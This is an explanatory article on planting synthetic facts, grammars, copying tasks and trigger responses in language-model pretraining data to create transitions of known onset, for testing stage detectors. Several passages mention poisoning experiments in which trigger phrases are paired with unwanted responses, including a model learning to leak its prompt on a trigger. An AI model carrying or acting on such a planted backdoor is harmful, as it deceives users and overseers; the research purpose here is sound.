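# Planting synthetic skills in pretraining data to create transitions of known onset

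## What a planted skill is and what it can show

A planted skill is a synthetic fact, task, grammar or trigger response that researchers put into a language model's training data so that they know where the skill came from and when the model could first have encountered it. Planted skills are mainly used to test procedures that look for sudden changes during training. Several groups have built such procedures, but an ordinary training run has no known correct answers to check their results against. A planted skill provides only part of this information, because the experimenter controls when the data arrives but not when the model learns from it.

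### Training, checkpoints and loss

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, a long first phase of training on a natural mixture of web text, books and code. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Each adjustment, computed from one batch of text, is called a training step.

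Researchers periodically save copies of a model's parameters during training, called checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia, a public suite of language models with 154 checkpoints per run: eleven from the first 512 steps, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The checkpoints don't directly record what happens between them.

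The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats when *p* is one half and 4.6 nats when *p* is one in a hundred. Researchers usually plot the average over many tokens, which falls smoothly through most of training.

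### Stages, and the detectors that look for them

A transition is a short stretch of training in which some behaviour or internal structure changes much faster than before or after. A stage is the period between two transitions. Researchers also call transitions "phase changes", "phase transitions" or "breakthroughs", more or less interchangeably.

The standard natural example is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. It relies on a previous-token head in a different layer, which copies information from each token to the next. The induction head uses that information to find what followed A last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training and found that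 these heads form early and abruptly in every model with more than one layer. In the same window, the models get better at using earlier context and the training loss shows a visible bump.

Most transitions leave no such bump. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, recorded the loss on individual tokens while a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss sat on a plateau, dropped within a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. Different tokens dropped at different times, and the sum of all those drops was a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, make a similar case and use a formula for when a breakthrough starts. For a score *f* that rises as the model learns, it picks the step *t* that maximises

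[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

which is the point where progress accelerates most, judged over a window of Δ steps. A formula of this kind returns a date for any curve at all, including one on which nothing of interest happened.

A stage detector is a procedure that takes in checkpoints, or statistics logged during training, and reports the steps at which training entered a new stage. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses one based on the local learning coefficient, a quantity that is low when there are many ways to shift the parameters slightly without changing the loss. The method estimates this coefficient at many checkpoints, smooths the resulting curve, and treats each plateau, where the slope is close to zero, as a boundary between stages. On a two-layer language model with about 3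 million parameters, it found boundaries near steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, which divide training into five stages.

To check the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues looked for other changes in the same periods. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage, learned common longer phrases in the second, and formed the two parts of the induction mechanism in the third and fourth. They found no other change in the fifth. It could be a false alarm or a real change that their other metrics missed, and there is no way to tell from this run. They also say that the model may have undergone changes too small to show in the curve, so the number of missed changes is unknown too.

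Other researchers date natural transitions in much the same way. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) places one in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, based on accuracy on a grammar test, which rises from about 50% to above 90%, and on the similarity of the model's internal activations from one checkpoint to the next. Detectors use the same kind of statistics, so such a date is not an independent standard for grading them. This date is also imprecise, since the interval ends about thirty times further into training than it starts.

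Even the existence of a jump can depend on the metric. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes an unsettled dispute over this. Some researchers attribute sudden gains to metrics such as accuracy, which register no improvement until performance passes a threshold, while others still find sharp jumps with continuous metrics.

The cause is no easier to establish than the date. Induction heads and the use of context appear together, but as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this does not show that one produced the other. Olsson and colleagues had to alter the architecture to get further evidence. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models went through the transition earlier. This makes induction heads the best-understood natural transition and a reasonable test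 for a detector, but they are only one mechanism, and people who build detectors already know to expect it.

### Positive and negative controls

Experimental scientists routinely use controls to test an instrument they cannot otherwise check. *The controls that got out of control* (Schneider, 2025) describes the two kinds used in biology. A positive control applies a treatment whose effect is already known, to verify that the procedure works. A negative control leaves out the treatment or a crucial component, so any effect that still appears must come from something else. For a stage detector, the positive control is a run known to contain a transition, and the negative control is a blocked run, in which the model cannot learn the skill.

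Physicists do something close to planting. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes how the LIGO observatory physically moves the test masses in its detectors to imitate a passing gravitational wave, then compares the signal recovered by the analysis with the one put in. This tests every step from the hardware to the statistics.

If a detector misses a planted skill, the first thing to check is whether the model learned the skill at all. As Schneider says of controls generally, an unexpected result is usually due to a flaw in the set-up. If the model did learn the skill, from a large amount of planted data and with a sharp jump in behaviour, the detector has missed about as easy a target as anyone can build. Its failure to find transitions in training on natural text is then very little evidence that there were none.

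*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests interpretability tools, which try to read a model's workings from its internals, on 720 models trained to follow known decision rules. When a model gave no explanation of its decisions, or a false one, tools based on gradients improved predictions of its behaviour by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues concede that planted rules are less realistic, but argue that the failures are still informative because a tool that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to work in a harder one.

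Hoogland and colleagues expect their method to detect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, so missing a single planted fact would be weak evidence against it. To test a detector, a planted skill has to produce the kind of change the detector is meant to find.

Passing is much weaker evidence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested an estimator of how steeply the loss rises when a model's weights move in a given direction. The test used two planted directions, one in which the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance and one in which it grows as the square. The estimator returned 4.00 and 2.00. This shows that it works on that model for signals that clean, but not whether natural signals are as clean.

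The size of a planted signal also matters. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) tested whether measurements of a network's weights and activations could be used to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike to a disturbance. The measurements did not do this convincingly, and Truong injected an artificial signal to check whether the test was just insensitive. The test detected the injected signal only when it was substantially larger than the corresponding component of the real measurements. Truong concludes that insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the failure, but this control does not appear to show that the test could detect a signal as small as the real component.

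Negative controls are blocked runs, in which the model cannot learn the planted skill. A detector that raises alarms on these runs gives no reason to believe its alarms elsewhere. Raising none is not enough to show that a detector works, since a broken one may never raise an alarm, so positive controls are needed too. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a paper on auditing the answers of language models, keeps the structure of real answers and plants known effects in some datasets and none in others. Any flag in a dataset with no planted effect is a false positive. Pretraining is messier because a model that cannot learn the planted skill still learns everything else in the natural mixture, so an alarm on a blocked run may mark a genuine transition that nobody planned.

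In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained image encoders, networks that turn pictures into internal features, on synthetic pictures generated from three known factors. Because the factors were known, Kakati could measure at every checkpoint how well the features still carried them, which nobody can do for natural images. These measurements showed that in nine of ten runs at the default settings, the encoder abruptly lost part of what it had learned, while the training loss kept falling and most of the eleven standard monitoring signals kept improving. The best pairing of a signal with an alarm rule, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in 9 of 26 declines.

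Kakati knew what to measure in that study, however, but still had to estimate the onset. The estimate was the first checkpoint after the peak at which the score had fallen by a fifth of its eventual drop.

### Three different dates

The same is true of planted skills, which makes them different from the false waves in LIGO. The physicists choose when a false wave appears in the instrument, whereas an experimenter who plants a skill chooses only when the data appears. The skill shows up in the model later, at a time the experimenter doesn't set.

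In a hypothetical run, a model trains on the natural mixture alone for 10,000 steps. The experimenter then starts adding random strings of tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, so that a model able to copy can predict the second half. The experimenter also sets a criterion in advance, such as completing 80% of unseen test strings.

| Step | What happens | Name | How the experimenter knows |
|---|---|---|---|
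| 10,000 | Planted data first appears | Insertion step | Set by design |
| 13,000 | A copying mechanism first shows up inside the model | Formation step | Measured on the model's internals |
| 14,000 | Copying first crosses the 80% criterion | Acquisition step | Measured on the model's outputs |

The lag, the acquisition step minus the insertion step, is 4,000 steps. A detector that raises an alarm at step 13,200 has a lead time of 800 steps. A detector that raises its alarm at step 10,050 has most likely responded to the arrival of strange text, because the model has learned almost nothing about copying by then. It would score very well if measured against the insertion step, even though a far simpler tool could have detected the same change in the data.

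The two measured dates depend on how far apart the checkpoints are and how the event is defined. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, an event dated to step 14,000 happened somewhere between steps 13,000 and 14,000, and Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) at first defined the event in a run as the point where a score reached half of that run's own maximum. After outliers distorted the results of this rule twice, Howe replaced it with an absolute threshold, which requires the model's advantage on repeated sequences to reach 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold gain in probability, at two evaluations in a row.

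Formation is the hardest of the three to determine. Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later made up the induction mechanism had begun to pass information to each other before the attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. The formation step therefore depends on which part of the mechanism one measures and how.

The lag varies even when the design is fixed. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters. Repetition was in the data from the beginning, so the insertion step was zero and the lag equals the acquisition step, which ranged from 5,650 to 7,400. The previous-token head crossed its own threshold a median of 975 steps before the behaviour did, and that gap more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update.

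Model size has a larger effect. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes on a simple repetition task. Larger models learned it earlier on average. All ten seeds learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some never did at smaller sizes, so those runs have no acquisition step or lag to report. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the loss on a given token of ordinary text dropped at about the same time in three independent runs. Their models were larger, and size may make the timing more consistent. Until someone settles that, an experimenter who plants a skill in a small model needs several seeds.

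The effect of dose is clearest at zero. When Howe removed all repetition from the same synthetic language, the previous-token head never formed in any of ten runs. Above zero, more exposures would presumably shorten the lag, by an amount that depends on the planted skill.

### Four kinds of plant

Planted facts are invented statements, for instance about people who do not exist, so the model can only have learned them from the planted text. Planted grammars are artificial languages whose rules the experimenter wrote, so the experimenter can calculate how well a model at each level of understanding should predict them. In copying and rule tasks, the model must carry out a procedure, such as repeating a string or applying a hidden rule to new inputs, which it cannot learn by memorising examples. Triggers are rare phrases that are paired with a particular response in the training data, so the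 trained model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

Researchers disagree about how far results from planted skills apply to natural learning. Critics argue that planted text stands out from the text around it, so a detector may succeed by picking up that difference. Defenders reply that knowing a skill's exact source is worth some loss of realism, and that experimenters can make planted text progressively harder to distinguish from the natural mixture.

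## How to build a training run with a planted skill

Anyone planting a skill has to choose the skill, the text it replaces, when it appears in training and how much of it the model sees. The experiment also needs a twin run, and checkpoints close enough together to show the plant's effect. Most of the practical experience comes from researchers studying memorisation and data poisoning, who cared more about what the finished model retained than about when it changed. With some changes, their designs can be used to test detectors.

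In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family, whose data and code are public, for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%. They applied the same modifications when training three more models, with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

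| Experiment | Tokens changed | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | Texts about invented entities, at a frequency adjusted during training |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | Synthetic school arithmetic problems with worked solutions |
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Test questions with their answers, repeated 4 to 144 times |
| Memorisation patterns | 246 million | Dialogues, most of them ending in an unusual string of tokens |
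| Verbatim memorisation | 1.1 billion | Removal of 1,000 passages that the unmodified model could recite |
| Gaussian watermarks | 209.7 million | Random noise added to the numerical form of the input tokens |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Trigger phrases paired with unwanted responses |
| Forgetting curves | 19 million | Nine whole batches swapped for other ordinary text |
| News articles | 152 million | Articles inserted whole or in pieces, up to 100 times |
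| Random replacements | 1.5 billion | Ordinary text swapped for other ordinary text |

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and the main findings came out as before.

### Choosing a skill the model can learn

A planted skill has to be something the model lacks beforehand and can learn. In the reasoning experiment, the smallest model was too small to learn the skill well. The 500,000 training problems needed up to ten steps of arithmetic on numbers that wrap around at 23, like hours on a clock. By the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 99.6% of new one-step problems, 51.5% of five-step problems and 9.1% of ten-step problems. The 546-million-parameter model did worse, but still better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had never seen the problems. The 179-million-parameter model, trained on the same data, did poorly even on the easiest problems.

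That small model learned to leak its prompt when the trigger phrase appeared, and it answered some of the questions about invented entities, so it could learn from planted data. But it did not learn the reasoning task. Its run therefore has no acquisition step for that task, and a detector that reports no transition there is correct.

The acquisition criterion also has to be higher than any score the twin run reaches. The natural mixture teaches some arithmetic, so the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 39.2% of one-step problems, compared with 4.3% for guessing. An OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters started at about 80%. A criterion of 80% on one-step problems would therefore suit the smaller model but mean almost nothing for the larger one. On two-step problems, the planted 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at 78.9%, so by the same criterion it never learned to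 solve them.

### Clearing the skill from the natural mixture

If the natural mixture already contains the skill, the insertion step no longer marks the model's first encounter with it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) checked for this thoroughly in *Hubble*, a suite of models trained with and without planted book passages, biographies and test questions. For planted texts longer than 10 tokens, they searched the whole corpus and deleted matching documents. A text of up to 40 tokens had to match in full, while a longer text only needed to share a stretch half its length. This removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total. Short test questions would have matched too many unrelated documents, so when one matched, they dropped the question and left the corpus unchanged.

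Planted items can also leak into the items held back for comparison. Wei and colleagues randomly left some items from each test set out of the training data, so that they could compare items the model had seen with items it had not. In one set, on sentences with omitted words, many items shared the same first sentence. The model trained with planted data scored above 50% on the held-back items, while the model trained without it scored close to zero. Wei and colleagues therefore had to stop using that set to measure the effect of repetition.

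Deleting exact matches of a text from the training data often doesn't stop a model from learning the ability. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced every training sequence that contained any of 1,000 passages the unmodified model could recite, many of them software licences and other boilerplate. A model trained on the modified data still completed 74.4% of the passages word for word. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They chose facts that an OLMo 2 model had learned between two checkpoints, then repeated the training from the earlier checkpoint without the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. To prevent the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned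 either half, which was 17% to 44% of the data.

Inventing the skill avoids nearly all of this. It is still worth doing a quick search for accidental matches and testing the twin run, which should stay at chance throughout.

### Replacing text instead of adding it

The planted text can replace some of the natural text or be added to it. Adding text makes the run longer or shifts all the later text to different steps, so the planted run and its twin no longer train on the same natural text at the same time. Replacement keeps the batches, the run length and the order of everything else fixed, but the planted run loses a little natural text.

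Both large projects used replacement. Wei and colleagues inserted the planted text between two documents in a 2,048-token training sequence, then cut the sequence back to its original length. They put at most one planted text in a sequence and never split one across two sequences, as often happens to ordinary documents.

### Setting the dose

The total number of planted tokens is hard to interpret without the number of training steps and the batch size. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted 180 million tokens of reasoning problems over 100,000 steps, or 1,800 tokens per step. Each batch held about 2.1 million tokens, so the planted problems made up 0.09% of it. At 360 tokens per problem, each batch contained five problems.

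| Same 180 million tokens spread over | Planted tokens per batch | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | 1,800 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 steps | 18,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 steps | 180,000 | 8.6% |

The setting in the bottom row would probably disturb the whole model. Bordt and Pawelczyk tried different shares in short runs of 100 steps, starting from a saved checkpoint. At 0.001%, they generally saw no effect. At 0.1%, accuracy on the simplest reasoning problems rose by 20 percentage points. At 5%, the loss on ordinary text went up slightly. A detector that goes off in such a run may be reacting to general disruption rather than the skill.

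The result at 0.1% is also surprising because 100 steps at that share contain only about 210,000 planted tokens, or fewer than 600 problems. The checkpoint could already solve some of these problems, and it may mostly have been learning their format. If so, the change a detector would have to find is much smaller than the accuracy suggests.

Neither a planted text's share of the data nor its number of exposures is enough to describe a dose. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, planted a 194-token passage once while training a small model. It made up 0.07% of its batch, nearly the same share as the reasoning problems had in theirs. Fifty steps later, the model predicted the passage only about 0.04 nats per token better than it otherwise would have, and by the end of training the difference was no longer detectable. Wei and colleagues planted the same texts, with the same number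 of exposures, in runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models in the longer runs memorised less on nearly every test.

An experimenter can adjust the dose during training according to the model's progress. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this for knowledge acquisition, using four texts about invented entities from a 2024 dataset by Chang and colleagues, each paraphrased 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps, a control algorithm measured the probability the model gave to the correct answers on a set of questions and compared it with a target that rose linearly from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end. If the probability was more than 5% below the target, the algorithm doubled the number of texts for the next 1,000 steps, and if it was more than 5% above, the algorithm halved it. This produced large swings early on, so they limited each change to 256 texts from step 19,000 and to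 64 texts from step 59,000.

The probability followed the target noisily and ended at 0.05, at which point the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The algorithm had used 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per invented text, which Bordt and Pawelczyk offer as a rough estimate of how many tokens the model needs to learn such knowledge robustly. They warn that the paraphrases came from a small language model and may have been less informative than natural text.

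This controller is unsuitable for testing a stage detector because it keeps learning gradual, and the test requires a sudden jump. It also makes the dose depend on what the model has already learned, so the experimenter can't determine afterwards how the dose affected the lag. It would be more useful in a pilot run to find a dose that works, which the experimenter could then fix for the real run.

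### Choosing when the data arrives

A uniform schedule spreads planted text evenly over the whole run. Bordt and Pawelczyk used one for most of their experiments. It disrupts training the least, but planting begins at the start of the run, when the model is learning everything else fastest, so a detector's alarm at step 3,000 could have many causes. If planting starts later, any alarm before that step must have another cause. Limiting planting to a window also gives a known end step and shows whether the skill lasts without further exposure.

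Wei and colleagues tested the effect of limiting planted texts to one window of training. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters for 48,000 steps, each on 100 billion tokens. One model received the texts only in the first half of training, one only in the second half, and the other four in one quarter each. The team compared these six with a model that received the texts throughout and one that never did.

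The model trained on the planted texts only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end. The one trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than the model that received them throughout. At intermediate checkpoints, Wei and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to Wikipedia passages planted 256 times, and how often it assigned a higher probability to the planted version of a sentence than to a paraphrase. In all four quarter-window models, both measures rose while the texts were being added, peaked when the last had been added, and then declined.

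The model trained on the first-quarter window did learn the texts, but a researcher who tested only the finished model would have concluded that it hadn't. Planting a skill in a window can produce an acquisition step and later a loss of the skill, so the experimenter needs to decide in advance whether an alarm during the decline counts as a false alarm.

Fitting the same texts into a quarter of the steps quadruples the number of planted texts in each batch of 1,024 sequences, from about 17 to about 68. That could account for some of the difference between the last-quarter model and the one with uniform planting. The four quarter-window models all had the same concentration, but they differed in how long they trained after the window closed and in the learning rate during it, which fell steadily over the run. The results show that models retain more from texts planted late, but not how much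 of this is because a model learns differently late in training and how much is because it has had less time to forget.

The learning rate causes a more serious problem when it changes at the moment of insertion. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes models that train first on synthetic data and then on natural text, in two separate runs, each with its own 500-step warm-up in which the learning rate climbs from a low value. This is a reasonable way to study whether synthetic data helps, but the data and the learning rate change together at the boundary, and either change could trigger a detector there. Speck and Shepard inserted their passage at step 200, exactly when the warm-up ended and the learning rate reached its peak. Their comparison is sound because their twin runs had the same schedule, but if a detector were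 applied to only one run, either change could trigger it.

### Keeping a twin run

The twin run shows what would have happened without the planted skill. Bordt and Pawelczyk only had to train the last 10,000 steps of theirs, because the developers of OLMo 2 had already trained and published the unmodified model. They gave their modified model the same starting parameters, the same data order apart from the experiments, and the same learning rate for the first 90,000 steps. They then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000 steps, and did the same to the public model from its step-90,000 checkpoint.

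The runs with and without the experiments performed about equally well. The final loss on held-out text was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without. On 10,000 benchmark questions unaffected by the experiments, accuracy was 55.15% with them and 55.51% without, a gap smaller than the standard error of either score. Even after 70% of training, the two training-loss curves rose and fell together from one batch to the next. Shuffling the data order for the first ten steps appeared to change the loss more than the experiments did.

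This is good evidence that planting at such doses does not disturb the rest of training, though the 1.8% overstates how much unfamiliar text the model saw. About 2.6 billion of the 3.7 billion changed tokens were ordinary text from the same source as the text they replaced, so only about 0.55% of the data differed in kind from the original. The comparison also uses only one pair of runs, so we don't know how much the gap would vary with another seed.

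A twin that differs only by the plant can still mislead. Speck and Shepard trained 32 models with 124 million parameters each, in four versions for each of eight seeds. Three versions included a passage once, at step 200, which was prose about a real person, prose about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth, the twin, had no such passage. They confirmed that the four versions for each seed had identical parameters up to step 199, and the only difference in training after that was the one replaced row of text.

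The planted runs nevertheless ended up far from their twins, with parameters 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds. The average gap in training loss fell below 0.0001 ten steps after insertion, grew to about 0.01 by step 300, and then slowly shrank. These differences were about the same size whichever passage was inserted, even random characters, because small differences in parameters grow as training continues. Anyone looking for the moment a planted run diverged from its twin would have found a convincing transition around step 300 that had nothing to do with what the model learned.

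Speck and Shepard avoided this by comparing planted runs with each other. To measure learning of the passage about the invented person, they compared models that had seen it with models that had seen the other prose passage in the same place, so the drift common to both cancelled out. When they used the plain twin for comparison instead, the largest difference at the end of training was on a passage that the planted models had never seen. A detector test therefore needs a second control run besides the twin, in which unrelated text of the same length replaces the same natural text, to separate the effect of planting the skill from the effect of planting any text.

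Identical settings don't always give identical results. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of OLMo 2 training from the same checkpoint with the same data and got different results each time, which they attribute to small numerical differences when many GPUs share the work. They ran each version three to five times and reported the spread. At that scale, a difference between a planted run and its twin can be attributed to the planted skill only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of the twin.

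### Starting from scratch or from a checkpoint

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute. Wei and colleagues needed about 1,130 GPU-hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and about 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Bordt and Pawelczyk's main run used eight GPUs for 15 days.

When the plant starts partway through training, the runs can share most of this computation. The experimenter trains once up to the insertion step, saves the full training state, and starts several continuations from it: one with the plant, one with unrelated text, one with neither, and perhaps others with different doses. Researchers who plant trigger phrases also work from saved checkpoints.

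"Everything" has to include the state of the optimiser. AdamW, the optimisation algorithm in Bordt and Pawelczyk's runs and many others, keeps two running averages for each parameter. With *g* as the current gradient, the direction and steepness in which the loss changes with that parameter, they are updated as

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*  and  *v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²,

and, apart from small corrections, the parameter then moves by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. In an established run, gradients from successive batches partly cancel in *m*, so most parameters move by much less than the learning rate. If someone loads the parameters but not the averages, both start again from zero. After AdamW's standard correction for an empty start, the first update has *m* = *g* and *v* = *g*². The ratio is then 1 or −1, and nearly every parameter moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient.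 The model gets a jolt at exactly the step when the planted data arrives.

The learning-rate scheduler also has to be restored, or a new warm-up will begin at the insertion step. Nadkarni and colleagues restored the optimiser state, the learning rate, its schedule and the order of the remaining documents, so that the runs differed only in the documents they had changed. Bordt and Pawelczyk point out that a large, abrupt change in the data can still make training unstable, because a resumed run has no warm-up. This is another reason to keep the dose low or raise it over several hundred steps.

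A model resumed from a checkpoint also keeps what it has already learned. Induction heads form early in training, so a copying task planted at a late checkpoint would mostly use a mechanism that already exists. To watch induction heads form, the experimenter has to plant the task before they do.

### Spacing the checkpoints

Some effects of planted data last only a few dozen steps. When Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced a whole batch, the loss on its text was lowest about 25 steps after the model had seen it, possibly because of AdamW's running average of gradients, and then rose again. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would miss this. Even the 50-step spacing that Speck and Shepard used was too coarse for one of their results. In their training loss, recorded at every step, the gap between planted runs and twins shrank at step 210, but they had saved no parameters between steps 199 and 249 and could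 not tell whether the models themselves had moved closer together.

Skills that develop more slowly can be tested less often, within limits. Wei and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps, so each quarter-length window contains only six measurements. These are enough to see a rise, a peak and a decline, but not to date an onset more precisely than a sixth of the window.

The experimenter can date the acquisition step precisely by scoring the model on the planted skill every few steps without saving it. Saving that often through a whole run takes too much storage and is rarely necessary, so full checkpoints can be saved densely only from shortly before insertion until the skill has levelled off. If the detector works on saved checkpoints, their spacing limits any lead time it can show. If the onset falls between checkpoints, the experimenter can rerun that stretch and save more often.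 Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the first 10,000 steps of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model this way to get a checkpoint every 500 steps. Because of the numerical noise they describe, a rerun may not put the onset at exactly the same step.

### Planting several skills in one run

One run with ten plants costs a tenth as much as ten runs, and gives a detector ten chances to succeed or fail. The risk is that the plants affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk define what it would mean for them not to. Let *Yᵢ*(*S*) be the measured outcome of experiment *i* in a run that contains the set of experiments *S*. The experiments are independent if

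*Yᵢ*({*i*}) and *Yᵢ*({*i*} ∪ *T*) have the same probability distribution

for every experiment *i* and every set *T* of the others. In words, an experiment comes out the same whether it has the run to itself or shares it with any combination of the rest. If this holds, the experimenter can measure every effect by comparing one run that contains all the plants with one that contains none.

Checking the condition in full for ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, one for each combination. Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a substitute that needs less compute, called continual pretraining dependence testing. They took a public OLMo 2 checkpoint from step 100,000 and trained it for 100 more steps, with data from a single experiment making up about 1% of the tokens. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, and repeated this for each experiment in turn. In the resulting matrix,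 the entry in row *j* and column *i* is *Yᵢ*({*j*}) − *Yᵢ*(∅), the change in outcome *i* after training on the data of experiment *j*. Entries on the diagonal show each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the others show its side effects on other experiments' outcomes. A final row shows the results of training on all the experiments' data together.

To learn how much the scores vary on their own, they trained the model for 2,000 steps with no intervention and measured the scores every 100 steps. They also tried the method on ten standard benchmarks and found dependence between them, as expected. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Their own experiments had only small, statistically insignificant effects on one another. The result was the same with a checkpoint from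 step 1,000,000, with a dose of 0.1%, and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The method could not cover the verbatim memorisation experiment, which requires certain passages to be absent from all of training, because the checkpoint had already been trained on them. Its single-experiment rows compare plants two at a time, so an effect that needs three plants together could appear only in the final row, where opposite effects may cancel. Wei and colleagues ran a slower check that avoids the short horizon. They trained three additional models from scratch, each with only one of their categories of planted text (copyright, privacy or test questions), and each behaved like the fully planted model on its own category.

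Both checks have a larger gap when it comes to dating transitions, because they measure how well the model performs and not when it learned. Two plants could leave each other's final scores unchanged while one causes the model to acquire the other thousands of steps earlier. This is most likely when they rely on the same mechanism, as a copying task and an artificial grammar with repeated phrases might. A test that starts at step 100,000 would miss this effect, because the model already has the mechanism by then. To rule it out, the experimenter would have to use the acquisition step as the outcome *Yᵢ* and train from before the insertion step with each plant alone and with both together.

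## Planted facts: how fast they are learned and forgotten

Made-up facts are the simplest skills to plant, since one short text can hold everything the model has to learn. Whether learning them looks like a transition depends largely on whether the model has already learned to recall facts. If it has, it learns a new one in small jumps, each followed by forgetting. If it hasn't, it can train on the same facts for thousands of steps without improving, then start to learn them all at about the same time.

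### A jump at every exposure

The basic design comes from Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training from saved checkpoints of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, and inserted 120 passages written by GPT-4 about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, once every 100 steps. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but were paraphrased differently each time, and the last forty appeared once, at the start. After 1,000 steps, they continued training for 1,500 more on ordinary pretraining data alone.

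Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences, and the team measured the log probability of the correct ending at every step. Five sentences came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine several statements.

Let *ℓ*(*t*) be this log probability at step *t*, and let *tᵢ* be the step of the *i*-th exposure. The local acquisition maximum is the step at which the effect of that exposure peaks:

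*t*_LAM(*i*) = the step *t* with the highest *ℓ*(*t*), for *tᵢ* < *t* ≤ *tᵢ* + 50.

The peak comes late because of AdamW's running average of gradients. With β₁ = 0.9, the weight of a gradient falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, after 50 steps, which is why Chang and colleagues stop looking there. Effectivity is the size of the jump:

*E*(*i*) = *ℓ*(*t*_LAM(*i*)) − *ℓ*(*tᵢ*).

Retainability is the fraction of the total gain that is left *t* steps after the peak of the last exposure, number *N*. With *t*_pre as the last step before the model first saw the passage,

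*R*(*t*) = [*ℓ*(*t*_LAM(*N*) + *t*) − *ℓ*(*t*_pre)] / [*ℓ*(*t*_LAM(*N*)) − *ℓ*(*t*_pre)].

It equals 1 at the peak and 0 when the model predicts the ending no better than before it saw the passage.

The log probability jumped right after every exposure and then fell until the next one. The jump was largest for test sentences taken from the passage, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined statements. It was also largest the first time the model saw a passage, and larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than showing the model paraphrases of it, but also faster forgetting, so the two groups ended at a similar level. The curve for a repeated fact therefore rises and falls ten times, and none of the rises is an obvious boundary between two stages.

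### How forgetting proceeds

When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak, the points fell close to a straight line:

*R*(*t*₂) − *R*(*t*₁) ≈ −*a* · log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁).

For identical passages planted in the middle checkpoint of the larger model, *a* was 0.25 on the word-for-word sentences, so the model loses a quarter of the original gain with every tenfold increase in time. On the fitted line, about 60% of the gain remains after 100 steps and 30% after 1,500.

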